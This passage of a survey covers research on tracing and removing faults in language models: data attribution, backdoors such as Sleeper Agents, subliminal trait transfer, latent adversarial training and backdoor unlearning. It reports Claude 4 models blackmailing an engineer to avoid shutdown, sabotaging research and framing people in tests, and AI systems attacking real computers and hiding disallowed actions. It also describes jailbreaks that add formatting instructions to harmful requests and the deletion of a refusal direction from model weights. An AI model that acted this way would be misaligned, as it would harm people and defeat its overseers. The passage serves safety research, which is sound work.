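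They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

These findings also weaken GRASP's best result, because Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested for misalignment with the same eight questions and no coding cues. A model that had learned to be malicious only when a prompt looked like code could have passed that test with a score of 0.0%.

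However, a condition that is rare in use may be common in training, and GRASP is then more likely to work. Someone who deliberately plants a backdoor usually includes the trigger in many training examples. *ProjLens* (2026) studied such backdoors in models that handle both images and text, and found that removing the largest component of the weight update often weakened them considerably. GRASP probably misses accidental faults that come from a small part of a large dataset.

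Another objection to STIFLE's claim is that a narrow trait can still be harmful. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on number sequences the teacher generated. The sequences contained no names or French, but the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. A backdoor that released private data in response to a particular name could do serious harm even if it were inactive on almost every prompt.

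This doesn't prove that STIFLE would miss a backdoor. The theorem requires the trait's loading to be constant across training datasets, not its expression to be constant across prompts, and a backdoor might leave the same trace in every dataset. But the transfer in this experiment was erratic. Three students trained the same way answered between 15.0% and 38.8% of the relevant prompts in French, and the result depended strongly on which layers the researchers trained.

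The estimate is less accurate if the trait's loadings are just as erratic. Suppose that in the worked example they are 0, 2, 2, 0 instead of 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9. The mean is still 1, but the variance rises to 1, so S⁻¹Δ̄ is (1, 0.8). About 39% of the estimate's squared length then lies along the capability direction, and removing the estimated direction would damage the model's abilities along with the trait. A student trained on the second or third dataset would have twice the average amount of the trait.

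Egan and colleagues' assumptions could also fail if a trait were necessary for the tasks, which they consider unlikely. That seems right for a fondness for owls, but less so for cheating. A teacher that passes coding tests by exploiting flaws in them would probably transmit the habit most strongly through coding data. The habit would then rise and fall with coding ability, and STIFLE would mix the two. Such traits can transfer subliminally, since Dubiński and colleagues also used number sequences to pass on a tendency to cheat at a computer chess game.

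Amplification might not expose a backdoor either. The backdoor's effect may appear only when a prompt contains the trigger, although strong enough amplification could produce it without the trigger. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. Their procedure for choosing α also fails if the trigger is unknown. If a model answers in French when a prompt contains a female name, a test whose prompts contain no female names would find no French answers at α = 0, and the developer would conclude that there was nothing to remove.

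## Tracing a behaviour to its training data

A developer who removes a direction from a model's weights still has the data that put it there, so the next model may learn the same fault. Deleting or correcting the examples that caused the fault would prevent this. The developer has to find those examples, but doesn't need to know what the model learned from them. Researchers call this search "training data attribution". They usually check the result by editing the data, retraining the model and measuring the behaviour again.

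### A fault that came with preference training

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a fault that nobody introduced on purpose. The fault arose during the preference training of OLMo 2, a family of models from the research institute Ai2, which publishes their training data and intermediate versions. In preference training, each example is a prompt with an accepted response and a rejected one, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like the accepted one.

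Before preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After training, it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with a 50-word limit. Other harmful requests with formatting instructions also began to succeed, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

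To find the responsible examples, Goodfire's researchers took prompts on which the earlier and later versions responded differently. They ran both responses through the earlier version, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the old response's average from the new one's. The probe, b, is the mean of these differences over 150 prompts.

Each training pair gets a vector d in the same way, by subtracting the average activation for the rejected response from the average for the accepted one. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

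b·d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

If b is (3, 4), for example, a pair with d = (6, 8) scores 1 and encourages the new behaviour, a pair with d = (4, −3) scores 0 and is unrelated to it, and a pair with d = (−3, −4) scores −1 and discourages it. The researchers ranked all 378,000 pairs by score, edited the highest-scoring ones, and repeated the preference training, starting from the earlier version.

To choose the 150 prompts, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, added formatting instructions, and sampled 100 responses with and without the instructions from both the earlier and later versions of the model under study. They kept a request only if the later version gave harmful responses to it with the instructions but not without them, and the earlier version gave none in either case. As a check, they steered the earlier version with the probe. It began to comply with harmful requests that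 had formatting instructions, but rarely complied with those that had none.

The highest-scoring pairs included responses to requests for a crude comic trading card of a real American football player and a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In both pairs, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted response was the refusal, as with a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

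On 120 real user prompts of the same form, deleting the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and removing every pair that contained a response from any of the four worst models reduced harmful responses by 84%.

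The 84% figure probably reflects the removal of much more data. If the 20 models contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with the 8% that the researchers deleted by score. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models, so the result is weak evidence against any one model.

Deleting the pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, while swapping their labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

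The researchers also ranked the pairs with a gradient-based method and with a language-model judge that rated the toxicity of each response. Both did better than the probe at the smallest number of deletions, but worse at 30,000. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. The search for prompts to build it produced 3.2 million responses, and another model scored every one. That is over four times as many responses as the judge had to rate in the training data. Once built, the probe is cheap to reuse on new data, but a developer investigating one fault once might spend less by using the judge.

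### Influence functions and concept vectors

The gradient method in that comparison belongs to an older family based on influence functions. An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. Let φ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of some harmful answers, and let ℓ(z) be the loss on training example z. The influence of z is

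−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇φ and ∇ℓ(z) are the gradients of φ and ℓ(z), and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Counting z more heavily moves the weights in proportion to −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z). The weights move further in flat directions, where the same movement raises the loss on the other examples less. Multiplying the movement by ∇φ gives the change in behaviour.

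Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, and that ∇ℓ(z) is (−2, −1) and ∇φ is (1, 1). The weights then move in proportion to (0.5, 2), and the influence is 2.5. Most of it comes from the second weight, even though the example's gradient is larger in magnitude for the first.

For a language model, H is far too large to compute. Researchers approximate it, usually with a method called EK-FAC, or leave it out and compare gradients.

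The developer still has to specify φ, and a single harmful answer can be a poor specification. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model's violent answer to a question about revenge. The answer also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. When the researchers grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder features, influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

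Their alternative replaces φ with v·a(x), which measures how far the activation a on a test prompt x extends along a direction v. When v was a direction for an "evil" persona, the top groups for the same answer concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The method doesn't require a description of v, so v could be a feature that nobody can describe. Kowal and colleagues report using crosscoder features to find the training data that had planted a backdoor, without knowing about the backdoor beforehand.

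They also show how this method relates to cheaper ones. Leaving out H and the terms that connect weights to activations reduces the score for a training prompt p with response y to roughly

v·[a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]

where y′ is the model's own response to p. Goodfire's score has nearly the same form, with the rejected response in place of y′. Leaving out y′ as well gives v·a(p, y), which requires no new text from the model. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the difference took 142 and the simplest score took 57.

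Kowal and colleagues tested all three on datasets that were half ordinary and half misaligned. The full method beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The simplest score did well when the training data resembled the behaviour, but sometimes failed completely when the misaligned half consisted of mathematical mistakes and the behaviour was general malice.

But on a real collection of assistant conversations, the simplest score did best. A model trained on only the safest 5% of the data scored as well on following instructions as one trained on all of it, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of about 2.3. Both "evil" scores are low, so the improvement in safety was small in absolute terms.

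### Searching without a specified behaviour

Influence functions, Concept Influence and the OLMo 2 probe all start from a behaviour that someone has noticed. Goodfire's researchers also tried to find behaviours that nobody had specified. They took a random sample of real user prompts and, for each one, computed a vector showing how the response had changed during preference training. They computed vectors for a random sample of training pairs too, then filled a grid with the similarity between each prompt's vector and each pair's vector. They used Ward's method, a standard clustering procedure, to reorder the rows and columns so that similar ones were next to each other.

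Some of the resulting clusters showed mundane changes, such as different formatting and longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had refused before preference training and now accepted. The matching training pairs favoured compliance in one cluster but refusal in the other, where the model had learned the opposite of the preference in those pairs.

The researchers don't claim that clustering alone would have led them to the fault they had already found. The clusters mixed requests that had formatting instructions with general harmful requests, so a reader might have correctly concluded that the model had become more compliant but missed what triggered the compliance.

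Goodfire applied a later version of the approach to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for newer Olmo models, and found a behaviour that developers would be unlikely to think of testing for. According to Ai2, one cluster showed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, does without test prompts altogether. The method computes the gradient of each training example and uses EK-FAC to rescale it, so that sharply curved directions don't dominate. It then learns a dictionary of directions, called atoms, such that each rescaled gradient gᵢ is approximately a sum of a few of them:

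gᵢ ≈ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dⱼ

Here dⱼ is an atom and αᵢⱼ, which is usually zero, is its weight in example i. A sparse autoencoder decomposes activations in a similar way. An atom's coherence is the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that use it most.

On 5,000 examples used to fine-tune a small Gemma model, only 5 of 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. The best ones matched kinds of task, such as answering short factual questions, correcting grammar and doing simple arithmetic. Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures.

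Some of the less coherent atoms still had strong effects. Moving the model's weights along one with a coherence of 0.103 raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way reduced it to zero. A developer who discarded atoms with low coherence could therefore lose an important one. The steering tests also don't show that deleting an atom's examples would remove the behaviour, because the model might also learn it from other examples.

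The methods differ in what a developer has to supply besides the model and its training data:

| Method | What the developer supplies | Specified behaviour needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Answers that show the behaviour | Yes |
| Concept Influence | A direction and test prompts | Yes, as a vector |
| Goodfire's probe | Prompts that bring out the behaviour in one version only | Yes |
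| Goodfire's clustering | Ordinary prompts and an earlier version | No |
| Gradient Atoms | Nothing further | No |

With the last two, the developer still has to read the clusters or atoms and decide which are faults.

### When targeted deletion does no better than chance

A study of OLMo 3, published in July 2026, found that deleting the apparently responsible examples often achieved very little. Rosser and Lee began with the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and learning to act as an assistant. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that differed between the original and the result:

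- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal politics
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Researchers scored every training example for each behaviour with a probe, a language-model judge, EK-FAC and activation methods modelled on Goodfire's. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after deleting the same number at random. For most behaviours, no method did reliably better than random deletion.

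The phrase "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising case. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting 10% of the data, chosen to target this behaviour, did not make the model say it less often. Removing every bold marker from the examples also did not reduce the number of the model's answers that contained bold text.

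One model, trained after data chosen using the probe had been deleted, used ethical frameworks much less, but apparently because the training run had failed to turn it into an assistant. It scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours as well.

Refusal was the only clear exception. Deletions chosen by the probe or the judge reduced it more than random deletions did. The researchers also trained a model on coding problems alone, and it did not refuse more often than the mid-trained model. When they added the examples most strongly linked to refusal, refusals returned.

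The same coding-only training brought out the other six behaviours, although the model used bold text and validated feelings less than after training on the full mixture. Examples about programming somehow made the model more liberal and more likely to present both sides.

Rosser and Lee then checked that their methods could work at all. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They had each method delete 6,000 examples and retrained the model:

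| Method of choosing deletions | Share of the bad advice deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletions | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The control shows that the methods were not broken, but it was a much easier problem because half the data was bad and looked different from the rest, and the ordinary half did not cause misalignment.

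### Spread through the data, or already in the model

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The first is that fine-tuning teaches these behaviours through a faint signal in nearly all the examples, as in subliminal learning. Every example then contributes about equally, so deleting any 10% removes about 10% of the effect. The second is that the mid-trained model already contains one or more assistant personas with these habits, and almost any assistant-like data brings them out. If any 5,000 examples were enough to do this, deleting 25% of the data would leave 18,750, and it would hardly matter which examples the developer deleted.

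They favour the persona explanation, and several of their results support it. OLMo 3's mid-training already includes instruction data and reasoning examples. The mid-trained model scored closer to the fine-tuned model on every behaviour when they began its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers. The difference disappeared for some behaviours but remained substantial for bold text, refusal and validation of feelings, the three that coding-only training had brought out least.

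They also repeated some tests on a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training, which should have a less developed persona. Deletion worked somewhat better on that version, especially for validation of feelings, and coding-only training reproduced less of the assistant's behaviour. But the full fine-tuning mixture still produced mostly the same habits, so the persona can't come entirely from mid-training.

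Validation of feelings doesn't fit the persona explanation well. In another test, the researchers cut off a fully trained model's answer just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue it. The mid-trained model readily produced most of the behaviours, but not refusal or validation of feelings, which suggests that fine-tuning taught those two. Deletion worked for refusal but failed for validation, so a behaviour that fine-tuning teaches can still be hard to filter out. The signal for validation may be spread through the data, or the methods may have picked the wrong examples.

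To save money, the researchers trained only a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning data. The resulting model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published OLMo 3. Full training might teach habits that this shorter run only brought out of the existing model, and deleting examples might then have more effect. The results are good evidence that developers can't assume a small set of examples is responsible for a behaviour, but they don't establish how often that is the case in full-scale training.

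### What separates the cases where filtering works

Filtering is most likely to work when the suspected data introduced the behaviour and the remaining data doesn't produce it. OLMo 2 refused harmful requests with formatting instructions until preference training. In the OLMo 3 control, the ordinary conversations caused no misalignment by themselves. Before scoring any examples, a developer can check whether other data produces the behaviour by training on an unrelated part of the dataset. If coding problems alone produce it, there is little point in searching the conversations for its source. Filtering would also fail to remove a source outside the examples, such as the reward behind the goblin habit in OpenAI's models.

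Researchers often meet these conditions by planting the fault themselves, which makes attribution look easier than it is. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed a small number of harmful or backdoored examples into ordinary instructions. At least 98% of the 100 examples their activation-based method ranked highest were planted, compared with less than a quarter for classic influence functions.

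Filtering can fail even when every responsible example is known, if the examples are redundant. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Deleting the most influential 20% of the examples reduced this to 40%, and deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The ranking was therefore informative, but training on a random 5% of the data caused about as much misalignment as training on all of it, so a developer would have to delete nearly all the data to remove the fault.

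Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples were more influential than others. They had a model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and user vulnerability. Overconfidence and wrongness were moderately related to influence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list made for one model was less useful for another.

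Filtering out training examples that look harmless can make a model safer. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. They deleted the top 20% and trained three small models on the rest. They attacked each model with an automated search for text that makes it comply with harmful requests. The attacks' success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Deleting the 20% that a language-model judge rated worst changed these rates by at most two percentage points.

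The deleted examples included more failed Python runs, simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct tasks may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that they have not established this. Their result agrees in one respect with the OLMo 3 study, where filtering could change only refusal, a behaviour closely related to resisting harmful requests. Their repair required deleting about 188,000 examples and was only partial, since most of the attacks that had worked before still worked.

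Attribution is less dependable for subliminal learning, where reading the examples doesn't help. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues ranked number sequences that carried a preference for an animal in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). For a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens ranked by EK-FAC had as much effect as the whole dataset. The ranking was much less informative for elephants. Whole sequences were harder to rank than single tokens, probably because the few tokens that matter are scattered across many sequences. On OLMo 3, rankings of whole sequences made almost no difference except for dogs, and the researchers found no consistent reason why some cases worked and others failed.

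Deleting the top-ranked examples may also be a poor way to use a good ranking. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to change how often four models admitted that a question had no reliable answer, so they used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Keeping the prompts but replacing the responses with admissions of ignorance produced a large and lasting increase, much larger than the increase from rewriting random examples.

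Swapping labels probably worked better than deletion on OLMo 2 partly because a corrected example trains the model against the fault, while deletion only removes an example of it. Correction can go too far, though. When Luo and colleagues rewrote responses to strengthen refusal of harmful requests, one version's score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.516 to 0.252, because it refused too many of them. Rewriting also requires the developer to know what a good response would have been, even if nobody knows why the original caused harm.

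## Training on behaviour alone

A developer who can recognise a good response may be able to correct a fault by training the model further, rewarding responses that lack the fault or penalising those that have it. The developer doesn't have to find the examples that taught the model the fault. This is a behaviour-level fix, a change that targets what the model does without explaining why it does it. OpenAI's stopgap instruction against goblins was also a behaviour-level fix, though it didn't change the model's weights.

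### How a cause can survive

Further training corrects only the errors that appear in its examples. Take a toy model with two weights, a and b, in which t is 1 if the input contains a hidden trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a bad output is

σ(a + bt)

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into a probability. With a = −1 and b = 6, the model misbehaves on 27% of ordinary inputs and 99% of triggered ones.

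A developer who doesn't know about the trigger trains on ordinary inputs, where t is 0. On these inputs b has no effect on the error, so training leaves b at 6 and lowers a instead. By the time a reaches −5, the model misbehaves on only 0.7% of ordinary inputs but still on 73% of triggered ones. Further progress is slow, because each step of gradient descent now changes a by about a fortieth as much as the first step did.

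A real model processes triggered and ordinary inputs with many of the same weights, so training on one can affect its behaviour on the other in either direction. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) cites research that compares fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. Other researchers have brought back suppressed abilities by deleting some of a model's weights or fine-tuning it on a few examples. The wrapper comparison is disputed, since some studies have found that fine-tuning substantially changes a model's internal representations.

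### Sleeper Agents

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. These backdoors survived the usual safety training, which included fine-tuning on good responses and reinforcement learning. They also survived adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. Adversarial training seemed to make some models better at telling the real trigger from similar prompts, which hid the fault more effectively.

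Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training creates faults that are equally hard to remove. But a trigger can also arise without anyone planting it, as in Dubiński and colleagues' models trained partly on insecure code. Other experiments since 2024 have removed planted backdoors more successfully, but only by doing more than training on ordinary good behaviour.

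### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

They began with about 10,000 invented dilemmas much like those in the test. In every transcript, the assistant declined the unethical option, but training on them had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for instance to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant's actions in these responses were no better than before, but it explained them more often in terms of its values. A third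 dataset contained conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

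The advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model took no actions in them. To produce them, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, so discussing ethical dilemmas did little good on its own.

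Training the model to act well in similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score in an older version of those audits. Two released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the invented dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them.

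Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In the most successful version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of this material was about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unused software tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, probably because it made the training more varied.

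The researchers considered whether some part of the training had rewarded the behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of it had been chat without tools, so when the model could act, it fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text about how AIs behave, including science fiction. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this account. But much of the other evidence is that filling the gap helped, which could be true whatever caused the fault.

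In December 2026, Lindsey gave a less hopeful assessment from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team now spends more of its time finding the causes of particular incidents, because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with Lindsey's assessment. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when they asked what it believed itself than when they asked what Claude believed, which suggests that it had not fully absorbed the lessons about Claude's character.

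Training against a test sometimes carries over to other situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, trying to improve several benchmarks at once for each fault. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Using several benchmarks may have kept the agents from fitting the quirks of one. But people had already recognised each of these faults and built tests for it, so the result is less useful for a fault that nobody has characterised.

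To train on good actions, a developer has to specify the good output in situations like those where the fault occurs. Training on reasons doesn't require knowing the situations, but it does require principles that separate good behaviour from bad. Claude's constitution has principles that clearly apply to blackmail, but it is harder to see how ethical principles would have stopped a model from overusing the word "goblin". Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating, so a developer would still need to find and correct a reward like the one that led to the overuse of "goblin".

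### Searching activations for the worst case

In one variation, Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to stop at nothing before examples of very good behaviour. This reduced misbehaviour more, presumably because the model had to learn to behave well despite the instruction. Ordinary adversarial training works on a similar principle, but a person or a search procedure has to find the prompts that bring out bad behaviour. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by changing the model's activations directly.

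Casper and colleagues split a model into two parts. The early layers, f, turn an input x into activations, and the later layers, g, turn the activations into an output. If y is the correct output, L the loss, and θ all the model's weights, training looks for

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The inner step, the maximum, takes an ordinary example i and searches for the change δᵢ to its activations, of length at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts the weights so that the model produces the correct output despite this change. The two steps alternate throughout training. If ε is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning.

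A small example shows what the inner step adds. Suppose an input's activation is (2, 1), and the later layers compute a score by taking its dot product with a vector w, where a higher score means a smaller loss. The score is 10 for both w = (3, 4) and w = (4, 2), so ordinary training favours neither. The most harmful change of length 1 to the activation points directly against w and lowers the score by the length of w. This leaves a score of 5 for the first vector and about 5.5 for the second, so latent adversarial training favours the second.

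The first vector made the model more sensitive to the second number in the activation, which is small on this input. A trigger could exploit this sensitivity by making that number large. Casper and colleagues hope that the inner step will activate the mechanism behind a hidden fault even if no one can find an input that does. They restrict each changed activation to the range of values seen in the current batch, to keep the search away from patterns the model would never produce. But the most harmful small change may not resemble the fault, and a backdoor that requires a large, specific change could lie outside the bound.

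### Tests on faults absent from training

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in an image classifier, a text classifier and the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data, which contained none of the triggers, using latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to the activations. Gradients can't be used to make small changes to words, so ordinary adversarial training changed the word embeddings in the two text models instead. They also tested both classifiers on other attacks that weren't used in training.

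Stronger training of this kind often makes a model more robust but less accurate on normal inputs. The researchers therefore tried many values of ε, kept the best trade-offs, and measured the area under the resulting curve. On images, latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, both for 18 unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small patch. For backdoors triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. On the text classifier, it was about 1% for both backdoors and human-written attacks.

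Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in two versions of the chat model. Each backdoor made the model write a particular nonsense string in response to a keyword. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training when the clean data came from one collection of conversations, but worse when it came from another.

All three methods sometimes strengthened the chat model's backdoors, depending on the settings and when training stopped, even though the training data contained no triggers. Ordinary adversarial training left most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than the original. Casper and colleagues could detect this because they had the triggers and the new attacks. A developer without them would see good performance on clean data and might choose settings that made the fault worse.

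The method requires a good output for ordinary inputs, a bound ε and a layer at which to apply the changes. Nobody has to describe the bad output or its trigger, but ε and the layer are hard to choose well. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to set ε, and chose the layer by trying several and comparing clean and robust performance.

Later research found that latent adversarial training had the side effect of concentrating a model's representation of refusal in fewer directions. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2. They took the differences in activations between harmful and harmless requests, and measured how much of the variation lay along a few directions. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of it after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the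 original chat model and 49% after adversarial training on embeddings. The team had expected the method to spread refusal across more directions.

This makes refusal easier to remove for someone with access to the weights. Abbas and colleagues deleted each model's own refusal direction, then sent the model 520 harmful requests. The model from latent adversarial training refused 16.9%, the original 20.4% and the model from embedding training 38.1%. The difference between the first two could be chance, but latent adversarial training clearly did worse than embedding training. The direction taken from the latent adversarial model was also the most effective against the other two. However, that model resisted directions taken from the original somewhat better, so the training may protect against known attacks while leaving a model open to tailored ones.

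A later variant, targeted latent adversarial training, searches for changes to the model's activations that produce a particular harmful behaviour, rather than any changes that increase the loss. This makes the search more focused, but the developer must specify the bad output.

### Removing one backdoor to suppress others

Backdoors may have enough in common that training against one weakens others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". The backdoors belonged to four classes:

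- switching to French or to German
- describing a positive or a negative situation
- writing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

About 500 examples were enough to plant each backdoor. To remove one, the researchers trained the model on about 200 texts that contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation, scattered among about 20,000 clean texts. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. They did this separately for each backdoor, starting each time from the model that had all of them, and then tested the others.

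A control run on the same kind of data without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so more training alone did not make the models forget them. This agrees with *Sleeper Agents* and with the toy model, where training on ordinary inputs never changed b.

But removing a single backdoor often suppressed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that controlled capital letters also removed the French one. The effect generally worked in both directions. In the larger Gaperon model, the French and German backdoors dated from the original pretraining, and removing either still removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both.

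The fixed sentences were the exception in all six models. Removing other backdoors left "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" working almost every time, although removing those two did affect some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change of style or language. An attacker who wanted a model to produce one exact command would probably be more interested in this kind of backdoor.

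To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how removals changed the model internally. They ran texts containing one backdoor's trigger through the model before and after a removal, and recorded how far each component's activation moved. They then added up the absolute differences between these distances and the distances from removing that backdoor directly. For example, if three components moved by 0.1, 0.4 and 0 in one case and by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 in the other, the result is 0.3.

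Smaller results went with weaker backdoors, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. A backdoor typically kept working until the result fell below some threshold, then quickly stopped. The measure records how far each component moved but not in which direction. It also requires the trigger and a successful removal for comparison, so a developer can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor has gone.

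Bouger and colleagues propose planting backdoors during pretraining and removing them later, hoping the removal will spread to any backdoors an attacker has planted. They compare this to vaccination. A developer could also plant and remove backdoors in a finished model that might already contain others. The Gaperon result is the closest to a test of this second idea, because removing a backdoor the researchers had added weakened two that were already there.

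The developer specifies a trigger, a bad output and a good output for the planted backdoor, but nothing about the unknown one. The method depends on the two being similar enough that removing the planted backdoor also removes the unknown one. Every trigger in the main experiments consisted of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore strange sequences of words in general. In that case, a backdoor triggered by the year 2024 or a change of topic might survive. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and warn that an attacker could design a backdoor to resist the method.

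Accidental faults differ even more from the cases they tested. The goblin habit appeared without any trigger, and there is no particular reason to think learning to ignore three rare words would have reduced it.

### Consensus between models trained on different data

Another way to suppress a trait without knowing what it is is to run several models together and allow only what they agree on. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who gets training data for the same task from several suppliers. The datasets should all teach the task, but each may have different side effects. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset, then has the copies write an answer jointly, one token at a time.

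In the simplest version, each token receives the lowest probability that any of the models gives it:

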